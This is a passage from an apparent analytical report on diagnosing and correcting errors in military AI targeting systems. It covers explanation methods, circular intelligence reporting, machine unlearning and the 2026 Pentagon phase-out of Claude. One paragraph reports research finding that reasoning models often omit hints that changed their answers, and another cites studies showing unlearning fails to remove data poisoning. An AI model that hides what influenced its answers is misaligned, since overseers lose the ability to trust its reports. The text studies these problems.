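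Better records might have led investigators to the fault earlier. NORAD's spokesmen thought computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. On 28 May, six days before the first alarm, false missiles had appeared for six seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody had a file of similar incidents to compare this one with.

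In both cases investigators were looking for an intermittent fault in a system with many connected parts. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. An opaque model is harder to investigate in one respect, because its behaviour depends on all its weights together and there may be no faulty part to remove and test. But if investigators have a saved recognition model with its settings and inputs, they can usually repeat its error as often as they like, which makes it easier to investigate than a worn chip that may never fail the same way twice.

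### What explanations add

A replay can show that the model mislabels the lorry without showing what about the lorry causes the error. Researchers have developed several methods for finding the cause. According to Wood and Rebera, military and medical researchers strongly promote these methods. Even so, Wood and Rebera still classed language models in 2026 as opaque even in principle.

**Feature attribution** estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One version covers parts of the picture in many random combinations, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple equation to the results:

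score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Here *b* is a constant, and each *z* is 1 if its part of the picture is visible and 0 if it is covered. The weight *w* is that part's estimated contribution. If the lorry's long load has a weight of 0.6 and the road a weight of 0.02, the model probably mistook the load for a missile.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this method in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* and tested it on a deliberately faulty model. They trained the model to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which the wolves always stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Before seeing the attributions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

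Other attribution methods are less dependable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced models' weights with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same picture, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. Attribution is quick enough for routine use in 2026, but investigators should treat the result as a hypothesis and check it by changing the input.

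In a **counterfactual test**, an investigator edits the picture so that the lorry has a shorter load, or stands on a street instead of a military base, and sees whether the label changes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) could make a model misclassify up to 88% of images by pasting each object onto the worst background for it, even though the model otherwise recognised the objects correctly. More accurate models tended to depend less on the background, so newer ones may do better.

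Testing the model on edited pictures is probably the most useful of the methods for a targeting staff. They can do it without access to the weights and use it to answer practical questions, such as whether the model calls any large vehicle on a base a launcher. Its main weakness is that an edited picture may look unnatural, and the model may be reacting to the editing.

**A language model's stated reasoning** is the easiest explanation to get, since the user only has to ask for it or read the steps the model writes before its answer. But the model produces this text in the same way as any other, and it may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

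Both models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for models in use in late 2026. An investigator can run the same test on a current model by adding and removing the suspected influence. The model's stated reasoning is still useful as a list of leads. If it cites a report as the basis for a conclusion, the investigator can check whether the report supports that conclusion, though this does not establish that the model relied on the report.

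**Interpretability researchers** identify patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts, trace how one pattern leads to another, and then change a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate pattern for Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

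This is much stronger evidence than the model's own account, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Developers have since begun to use such methods on new models before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. These methods require the model's weights and specialist staff, so an armed force that rents a model would depend on the vendor to apply them.

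Explanations can also do harm if people take them as proof. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and system. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

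The effect depends on how easily people can check the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations that made a hard maze much easier to check reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers. The experiments did not involve targeting, but they suggest that a highlighted missile tube, which an officer can compare with the picture, is safer than a paragraph of confident prose. An investigator with a replay and a week to work can test either kind of explanation, but an officer with 72 seconds for each decision does not have time to test both.

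### Whether testing is enough

Some researchers doubt that armed forces need explanations. They argue that if a model has performed well in thorough tests under the conditions of use, users can rely on it as doctors rely on some drugs whose workings they don't fully understand. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, add that human decisions are often opaque too, so demanding more of machines would be a double standard. An officer who "had a feeling" about a building may be unable to give the real reason, and nobody can replay the officer's decision from the same starting point.

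Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests a related approach, in which people who use opaque systems see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect how a dog detects explosives, but learns when to rely on it by training with it. Wood accepts that the analogy has limits, and two matter for diagnosis. A handler may work with the same dog for years, while a developer may replace a model within weeks. A fault in a model also affects every unit that uses it, whereas a bad habit is confined to one dog.

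Critics of this view reply that no test can cover everything that happens in war. Probasco and colleagues note that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also cite research which found that developers had adequately validated few military models of tactics and operations, apart from those based on physics. Even without surprises, the number of possible conditions makes testing difficult. Five sensors, ten kinds of terrain, six kinds of weather, 20 vehicle types and four kinds of camouflage make 24,000 combinations. Testing each combination with 150 verified outcomes would require 3.6 million outcomes.

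Testers do not need to cover every combination if the model behaves similarly in most of them, but they have to know which differences matter. Explanations can help identify these differences. If attribution suggests that a model relies on snow, for example, testers can concentrate on snow. As opponents of explanation rightly argue, only a test can show whether the model does rely on snow and how often it fails as a result.

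Repair doesn't always require a full explanation. In 1980 engineers could not explain why a chip in the warning system had failed, but they knew where the false numbers entered the messages, so they blocked them there. However, the software change they had installed after the first alarm, before they found the faulty chip, failed to catch the second alarm quickly. It may be enough to know that a targeting model mislabels long lorries seen from directly overhead. Staff can then send those pictures to a person while developers look for the reason.

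Testing works best when someone can eventually find out the right answer. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability tests suit models that identify vehicles, since operators can, at least in principle, verify the label and have the model retrained if it is wrong. The tests are much less suited to language models that staff use to draft battle plans or predict an enemy's intentions. The outcome of a plan does not show whether the plan was sound, since the best one available may fail and one based on a false pattern in the data may succeed. Pfaff would judge the staff and the software together, by whether they detect and correct errors in their picture of the situation. That may be a sensible way to run a headquarters, but it gives an investigator little help with a single bad plan, because a replay cannot show what would have happened if the commander had chosen another.

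## Correcting contaminated intelligence records

Once investigators know why a model labelled a lorry as a missile launcher, developers can start repairing the model. But the false label is still in the target folder and in anything people have since written using that folder. Correcting those records is a separate job for different people, and it can take longer than the repair because nobody has a complete list of which records contain the error.

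### How one false entry multiplies

Suppose an analyst saves a record of the false launcher on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague cites it in a report on missile activity in the district. On Wednesday a language model summarizes that report and ten others on one page and omits the citation. On Thursday fusion software merges the launcher with a genuine intercept about a missile unit nearby. On Friday the first analyst looks for confirmation and finds a report, a summary and a map entry, all based at least partly on the analyst's own record.

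Circular reporting of this kind can greatly raise an analyst's confidence. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the yard holds a launcher, and a detection is five times as likely if it does. With *k* independent detections,

odds of a launcher = (1/9) × 5ᵏ

The report, the summary and the map entry all come from one picture of a lorry. One detection raises the chance to 36%, but an analyst who counts the three records as independent detections would put it at 93%.

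Analysts could sometimes spot a repeated claim because it kept the same wording. Language models remove this clue by rewriting the text. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted by Defense One, says that using these models "washes away signals about who the author is" and removes some of the context readers need to judge a report.

A language model may also retrieve the false launcher whenever someone asks about the district.

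### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, according to Intel Today's *On This Day — USAF Bombs Chinese Embassy in Belgrade* (2022). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away.

The CIA's director explained the error to Congress that July (Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). An intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but needed its coordinates. The officer estimated them from maps, using a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and mistakenly picked the embassy building.

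Reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in a database. Tenet called this process "circular" because it could not reveal that the original location was wrong.

The check for embassies near the target failed because every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had its address from before 1996, some four miles away. US officials had visited the new building several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address. But the report was mainly about something else, and nobody entered the address in the databases. Similarly, senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the 2019 note about the Minab school had reportedly sat in a tool with no connection to the targeting database.

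Tenet thought that blaming the Belgrade bombing on an outdated map, as people often do, missed the point, because any city map is out of date the day after it is published and reviewers were relying on databases. Agencies had built those databases to catalogue targets, so they gave embassies little attention. Managers also tended to cut database work first when resources were tight.

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*, Hamre (1999), then deputy defense secretary, testified that the target folder did not record how the analyst had located the building. If it had, he said, senior officers would have questioned the location. A single line of provenance, the recorded chain from a statement back to its source, might have prevented the strike. Hamre suggested adding a description of how the target was located to target folders, with higher standards for office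 buildings in cities than for unmistakable sites such as oil refineries.

One officer nearly caught the mistake. He remembered that the headquarters was a block away from the listed location and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He then found evidence that supported his doubts but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way.

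Afterwards, the DIA and the mapping agency set up faster procedures for critical database updates. Agencies also had to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Tenet's list of reforms did not include a similar requirement for schools or clinics.

### The correction procedure

Staff should first freeze the entry for the false launcher. They mark it as disputed and stop anyone from citing it or planning a strike from it, but leave it readable. If they deleted it, they would lose the reference number they need to find the products that used it. Freezing an entry on suspicion alone is usually worthwhile when a building might be a school, because a short delay to one strike does little harm. The delay does more harm when the target may be a real launcher that is about to move.

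Next, staff trace everything that people or software derived from the entry and decide whether to amend or withdraw each product. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020). The rules distinguish a "substantive revision", which changes a product's content without invalidating it, from a "substantive recall", which withdraws a product because of significant concerns about its accuracy, source or analysis. The district report may need only a new paragraph, but the agency should recall the summary if the launcher was its main point.

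The agency must then send a notice to everyone who received the original product, giving the reason, the action they should take and a contact. The type of notice must appear in the first two words of the title, and agencies may no longer use older terms such as "burn notice". Each agency must also be able to identify which of its own products relied on a recalled one, and must promptly warn the people who received those products. The rules also provide for a central database where users can check whether an agency has revised or recalled a product.

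ODNI's *Revision Recall* specification sets out a machine-readable format for the notices, so a program could in principle flag every map entry that cites a recalled report. Whether Maven does this is not public. The rules bind intelligence agencies and do not mention target folders, so it is also unclear how far they apply within a combatant command. ODNI still listed the memorandum in January 2026 but noted on its policy memorandums page that intelligence policies were under review.

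Staff also have to re-examine decisions that are still pending, such as a planned strike or a drone assignment. They should do this while tracing is still under way, starting with whatever will happen soonest. In the Belgrade case, a correction that arrived on 8 May would have been too late to prevent the strike.

Finally, staff have to keep old copies from restoring the error. In a database that replicates across many nodes, as MIDB does, one node might be offline when staff delete the launcher. When it reconnects, the other nodes could treat its old copy as a new entry and spread it again. Database engineers usually prevent this by leaving a permanent deletion marker, called a tombstone, but the marker does not affect copies in slides and spreadsheets.

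The recognition model can also recreate the entry. If the lorry is still in the yard when the next satellite passes over, the model will probably report a launcher again. Until developers repair the model, staff need a warning attached to that location. The warning should have an expiry date, since a real launcher might park there later.

### A worked example of tracing

These numbers are illustrative. One false record feeds four products, and each of those feeds three more, which makes 16 products in all. Suppose that people and software recorded 80% of the links between them. Staff can trace a product in the first group if its link to the false record exists. To reach a product in the second group, they need two links in a row. If *r* is the share of links recorded, and a gap is equally likely anywhere, the expected number of products found is

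4*r* + 12*r*² = 4(0.8) + 12(0.64) ≈ 11.

The other five stay in use. The chance of finding all 16 is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%.

| Links recorded | Products found, on average | Products still in use | Chance of finding all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 11.0 | Almost none |
| 80% | 10.9 | 5.1 | 3% |
| 95% | 14.6 | 1.4 | 44% |
| 99% | 15.7 | 0.3 | 85% |

Longer chains make tracing harder. If each of the 12 later products feeds three more, there are 52 products, and with 80% of links recorded, staff find about 29 of them. An analyst unaware of the recall may cite any of the other 23 and start the cycle again.

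Missing links near the original record hide the most products. In the 16-product example, a missing link from the original record hides one product and the three that depend on it, while a later one hides a single product. Armed forces that cannot record every link should therefore first record those that lead directly out of the database.

Staff can also search for the launcher's coordinates or reference number. If this finds three of the five missing products, the other two are likely to be ones that a language model rewrote without either detail.

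If an analyst needs two hours to decide whether each product is still valid, reviewing the 16 products takes 32 hours. If a recognition system makes 10,000 errors a day, as in the earlier example, and only one in 1,000 spreads as widely as the launcher error did, staff have ten such cases a day. Reviewing those would take 320 hours, or 40 analysts on eight-hour shifts, not counting the time spent tracing. Checking detections before anyone saves them as records takes much less time.

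### Rules on sourcing and AI labels

Staff can trace only the links that someone recorded. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from January 2015, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote must identify the source unambiguously and should cite the most original source that contains the information. This guards against circular reporting. If the district report, the summary and the map entry all cite the same satellite picture, a reader can see that all three rely on one piece of evidence. Analysts should also point out when the information in a source is much older than the source.

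The directive has exceptions that matter in war. It covers only the types of product that agencies have designated. In urgent military operations, agencies may send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. At the pace of the first 38 days of the Iran war, US forces would strike about 10,000 targets in those 30 days. Agencies must keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat sessions, but usually for only a year, which is shorter than the roughly three years that the wrong address for the Chinese embassy survived.

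ODNI has since added rules for AI. A December 2024 standard on open-source and commercial information explains how analysts should cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. ODNI's broader directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may omit this notice for operational or security reasons. They must also register their models centrally and keep data traceable between a model's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

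Federal law also addresses some of these issues. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the intelligence agencies' AI policies must include tracking linked systems when models change and documenting synthetic training data.

An "AI-influenced" label is a weak tool for correction. As AI becomes routine, most products may carry the label, and it does not show which ones came from the faulty model. To identify those products, staff need the model's name and version, and the records it used. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* cites the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights.

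It is also unclear how much of Maven's output these rules cover. The AI directive applies to systems that intelligence agencies use, and the Pentagon office that now runs Maven is not an intelligence agency. A target list that a combatant command produces with Maven may therefore carry no AI label.

### The Curveball recall

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed his accounts to DIA but did not let the agency question him. DIA eventually published about 100 intelligence reports of them.

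Analysts who could not examine the source judged him by his reports, which were detailed and technically plausible. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources. Two of the other sources had supplied only one report each. Intelligence officials had judged another to be a fabricator months earlier, but the estimate still used his reporting. A warning about a source does little good unless the people writing later assessments see it.

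In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated Curveball's eyewitness account of the mobile laboratories. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how the CIA and DIA published a paper in May that identified trailers found in Iraq as these laboratories. That paper also relied on Curveball. Officials had interpreted the trailers in light of his false reports, so the trailers appeared to confirm them. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disputed the identification within days.

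The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. DIA's director, Jacoby (2005), writes in the memo *CURVEBALL Background* that Iraqi scientists had denied Curveball's claims, his descriptions did not match the layout of the suspected sites, and his behaviour suggested that he was not being truthful. DIA and the CIA concluded that he was a fabricator and notified all the intelligence agencies. A former CIA officer whose memoir Prados quotes dates the official "burn notice" to June 2004. The notice came 16 months after Powell's speech, more than four years after the first reports, and after the United States had invaded Iraq.

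The agencies could have acted sooner. A CIA division chief said that a German official had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The agency's former deputy director, McLaughlin (2005), responded that such a warning should have led to an immediate formal notice and the withdrawal of some or all of the reporting. He and Tenet denied that anyone had told them of the warning. By the end of October 2003, analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was all false. Managers still waited, partly because they did not want to withdraw the reports and then find that his story was true. Some analysts also blamed the delay on concern about how a retraction would look.

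The managers could have warned readers without declaring the reports false, though their caution was understandable because a mistaken recall can deprive commanders of good intelligence. Under the 2020 rules, "significant concerns" about a source are enough for a recall, so managers no longer need proof of fabrication. A temporary "disputed" label might work better, because managers could remove it if the source turned out to be reliable. The five types of notice in the ODNI rules do not include such a label.

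### What a trained model retains

If a language model looks up records each time someone asks a question, deleting the false launcher prevents the model from retrieving it again. Staff must also clear any saved summaries and search indexes that contain it. Deletion does not help if developers have already trained the model on the record. During training, software adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of examples:

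*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*θ*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *θ* is the weights, *x* is the examples, *η* is the step size, and ∇*L* is the direction in which the model's error on those examples increases fastest. Every later step starts from weights that the false record has already changed. Developers cannot simply subtract the record's effect, because every later step would also have been slightly different without it.

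Developers can remove a contaminated record's influence completely by retraining the model from the start without it. Machine unlearning aims to do this with less computation. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, split the training data into separate parts, trained a small model on each part and combined the models' votes. To remove a record, they retrained only the model that had used it. This was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.5 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

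Dividing the training data saves less retraining when an error has spread. If developers divide the data into ten parts and the false launcher is in one, they retrain a tenth of the system. If 16 contaminated products are scattered at random, they will fall into about eight of the ten parts on average. Developers also have to divide the data before training, so the method cannot help with a model already trained on undivided data.

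For existing models, developers use approximate methods, such as training a model further so that it performs badly on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities. These methods often change the model's answers without removing what it learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

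Routine compression can undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but this rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' weights with less precision. Developers often compress models this way to run them on smaller computers, as a unit in the field might need to do.

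Privacy law may require a company to erase a person's data, but a commander mainly needs the model to stop reporting a launcher in the yard. Suppressing the false answer could therefore be enough without complete removal, provided that someone retests the model after every update or compression.

Unlearning has also performed poorly on the more relevant problem of bad training data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found that several methods failed to remove the effects of deliberately corrupted training examples from image classifiers and language models. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which developers have found only some of the corrupted data. Most methods, including full retraining without the known corrupted examples, worked well only when developers had found most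 of them.

Retraining therefore also depends on good records. If 1,000 lorry pictures carry a false "launcher" label and developers can trace only 800 of them, the retrained model will still learn from the other 200. The AI directive requires ODNI to set minimum standards for documenting training data, which should help. It also addresses the danger to secrets when exposure to data changes a model, but it gives no procedure for handling false data.

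These studies are from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods may do better. But as of late 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any armed force has used unlearning to correct a targeting model, and no generally accepted test that proves information has been removed from a large model.

Developers do not need to retrain a model after every bad record. One false label among 100,000 will probably have no measurable effect. They can check by running the model on verified pictures of similar lorries that were not in its training data. If it makes no more mistakes than before, correcting the records is enough.

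If the model repeats the error, developers can first try repairs that take fewer resources. For a language model, they can include the correction with every relevant question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Roi Cohen et al., 2023) found that a simple version of this approach handled the consequences of a changed fact better than methods that edited the model's weights. For a recognition model, developers can train it a little further on correctly labelled examples of lorries.

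When false labels are numerous or follow a pattern, and other repairs fail on new examples, developers have to correct or remove those labels and retrain the model. Someone may, for instance, have spent a year labelling every long lorry on a military base as a launcher. The armed force then has to put the changed model into service.

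## Withdrawing or replacing a model in use

Developers may need weeks to repair a model that mistakes lorries for missile launchers. Staff still have targets to check in the meantime, so their commander has to decide whether they should keep using the model. The commander often has to decide before investigators have found the cause of the errors, and may withdraw a sound model when the fault is an outdated database entry, like the one at Minab.

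### Five options and what each needs in advance

A commander who suspects that a model is faulty can keep using it with added checks, restrict it to some tasks, roll back to an earlier version, replace it with another model, or return to manual work. Each option requires preparation that is hard to do once a fault has appeared.

| Option | What it needs in advance | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add checks | Spare reviewers, and evidence that the model did not produce | Reviewers have only the model's output to look at |
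| Restrict | Test results for each task, and a way to switch the model off for one task only | Nobody knows which tasks the fault affects |
| Roll back | A saved copy that still has security approval and works with current data | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Replace | A second model that staff have already connected, tested and approved | The new model has faults that users don't recognise |
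| Work manually | Trained people, older tools and access to the original data | There is too much work |

A restriction works well if staff know which kinds of pictures the model gets wrong, such as those of long lorries seen from overhead. If they know only that it made three strange mistakes last week, they have to guess what to restrict.

Rolling back to the previous version removes a fault that an update introduced, but it brings back any faults that the update had repaired. It does not help if the fault comes from mislabelled pictures that developers used to train both versions. It also leaves in place every record that the faulty version created.

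Before replacing a model, staff can run the old and new ones side by side. If the two process the same 1,000 reports and give different results on 60, staff can check those 60 to learn which model is wrong more often, but this check will not reveal errors that both models make.

### When withdrawal saves work

Suppose a faulty model's errors cost a headquarters 200 staff-hours a day in false alarms and corrections. Doing the model's work by hand would take 120 extra staff-hours a day. Switching to manual work and back would cost another 1,600 hours once, for moving data and briefing people. Withdrawal therefore saves 80 hours a day, but it has to make up the 1,600 hours first. If *E* is the daily cost of errors, *M* the daily cost of manual work and *S* the cost of switching, the break-even time is

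*T* = *S* / (*E* − *M*) = 1,600 / (200 − 120) = 20 days.

Withdrawing the model saves time only if the fault would last more than 20 days. For a 10-day fault, keeping the model takes 2,000 hours and withdrawing it takes 2,800. For a 60-day fault, keeping it takes 12,000 hours and withdrawing it takes 8,800.

The fault lasts until developers have diagnosed it, repaired the model and obtained approval to use it again. If repair and approval take 12 days, keeping the model is the better option only if diagnosis takes less than eight days. With an opaque model, investigators may be unable to predict how long diagnosis will take.

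Suppose the fault is equally likely to last ten days or 60. Withdrawing the model immediately loses an average of 5,800 hours, compared with 7,000 for keeping it throughout. If investigators can identify which fault it is within two days, the commander should wait for their finding and withdraw the model only for the 60-day fault, which lowers the average loss to 5,480 hours. Waiting saves nothing if the investigators need ten days.

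A commander who follows the rule can also wait too long, because it supports keeping the model every time developers promise a repair in two weeks. After ten weeks of such promises, the errors have taken up 14,000 hours, while withdrawal on the first day would have taken up 10,000. The commander can limit the loss by treating a second missed repair date as a sign that the fault will last.

Restricting the model can make up for the time spent switching much sooner than withdrawing it entirely. Suppose long lorries make up a fifth of the model's work but account for 160 of the 200 hours lost to its errors each day. If handling only the lorries by hand takes a fifth of the manual work and a fifth of the switching time that full withdrawal would, the restriction saves a net 136 hours a day and makes up for the switching time in under three days.

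### Why deaths need a separate limit

This calculation compares hours with hours, so to include deaths, a commander would have to decide how many staff-hours a life is worth. Whatever the number, a large enough saving in labour would justify keeping a model that was getting civilians killed. Showing that a faulty model saved time also does not meet a commander's legal duty to verify targets.

The deaths would also be very hard to estimate. A model might support 300 strikes without a civilian death and then contribute to one that kills 150 people, with no sign of the danger in the record of the first 300. Staff also often learn of deaths late or not at all.

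Armed forces therefore need a fixed stopping threshold, which someone outside the unit sets before the campaign. Once errors reach it, staff stop using the model for strike decisions, without first weighing the disadvantages of stopping. One threshold could be one confirmed case in which the model's output contributed to a strike on a school or hospital. Another could be 13 errors in 150 verified outputs, the alarm level from the earlier audit example. Staff could still use the model to plan supply deliveries during the investigation.

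The main objection to a strict threshold for withdrawing a model is that it could push staff towards a worse method, since people working by hand also kill civilians by mistake, as in Belgrade in 1999. This is a reason to hold manual work to the same threshold. If staff cannot verify targets safely by either method, they have to strike fewer of them. An enemy might also fake an attack on a school to get a good model withdrawn, but requiring confirmation first would reduce that danger.

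### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

The best public evidence of how long it takes to remove an AI model from military use comes from the phase-out of Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out.

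The order followed a contract dispute rather than an error. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that government customers had otherwise given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before the government's order.

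The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo, dated 6 March and sent to senior leaders on 9 March, with detailed instructions for removing Anthropic's technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 180-day deadline that covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption. To get one, units had to show that they had no viable alternative for a mission-critical activity and submit a plan to reduce the risks. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exemptions could extend past the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

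Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, although some had heard earlier.

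Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a customer may not know that a program sends queries to an Anthropic model. An armed force withdrawing a faulty model would have the same problem, and any copy it overlooked would keep making errors.

Many users did not want to give Claude up. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes some staff "slow-rolling" the change and others preparing to return to Claude if the dispute ended. Some staff used Microsoft Excel to search large datasets they had previously queried through Claude. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but considered the change wasteful.

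The court cases gave them some reason to expect a reversal. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. Anthropic asked that court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

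Progress in moving away from Claude varied across the Pentagon. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude within Maven, its project director told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing Claude for operations in Iran. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

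On 10 September the technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The BBC's sources gave a later date, saying the military kept using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳's (2026) Taiwanese account of the BBC's report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Pentagon officials then confirmed that use had ended. Both accounts can be true if the remaining Iran work ran on systems other than Maven. It is also unclear whether Davies had exempted that work.

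The removal therefore took about seven months, ending a few days after the final deadline and more than a month after the first. In the earlier example, leaving a faulty model in use for 216 days, the time from the order to 1 October, would take 43,200 staff-hours, while withdrawing it and working by hand would take about 27,500. A force that needs seven months to replace a faulty model should not keep using it in the meantime if it can do the work another way.

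Removing a model after an error could go faster or slower than the Pentagon's effort to replace Claude in 2026. Staff would probably cooperate more if they knew the model was faulty, and commanders would feel more urgency. But the Pentagon had some advantages in 2026 that it might not have after an error. Claude still worked, so staff could use it until a replacement was ready, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A supplier facing blame for a fatal strike might be less willing to help. The 2026 case is also a poor guide to replacing recognition models because it involved only a language model.

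### How long recertification takes

A changed system needs recertification, a new approval of its security and performance, before staff can use it on military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected it to take months.

If Michael's account is right, the Pentagon changed the model in Maven in seven months, much faster than Saunders estimated. One likely reason is that Palantir's platform stayed in place and only the language model inside it changed, so there was less to approve. Testers may also have done less work than usual. No public record shows which tests the new models passed, so the seven months aren't evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can change a model safely.

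During the phase-out, a memo of 9 March moved the job of authorising Maven and its cloud systems from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DefenseScoop reported. Michael, who heads that office, was also leading the search for replacements. This may have saved time, but it left one office in charge of both finding a new model and approving it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rush to reorganise Maven had probably left security flaws.

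A supplier that has never done classified work must also wait for a security clearance. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave it a top secret facility clearance. The vetting covered the company, not its model's performance, and the Pentagon can vet several suppliers before it needs them.

### Changing the model and retraining its users

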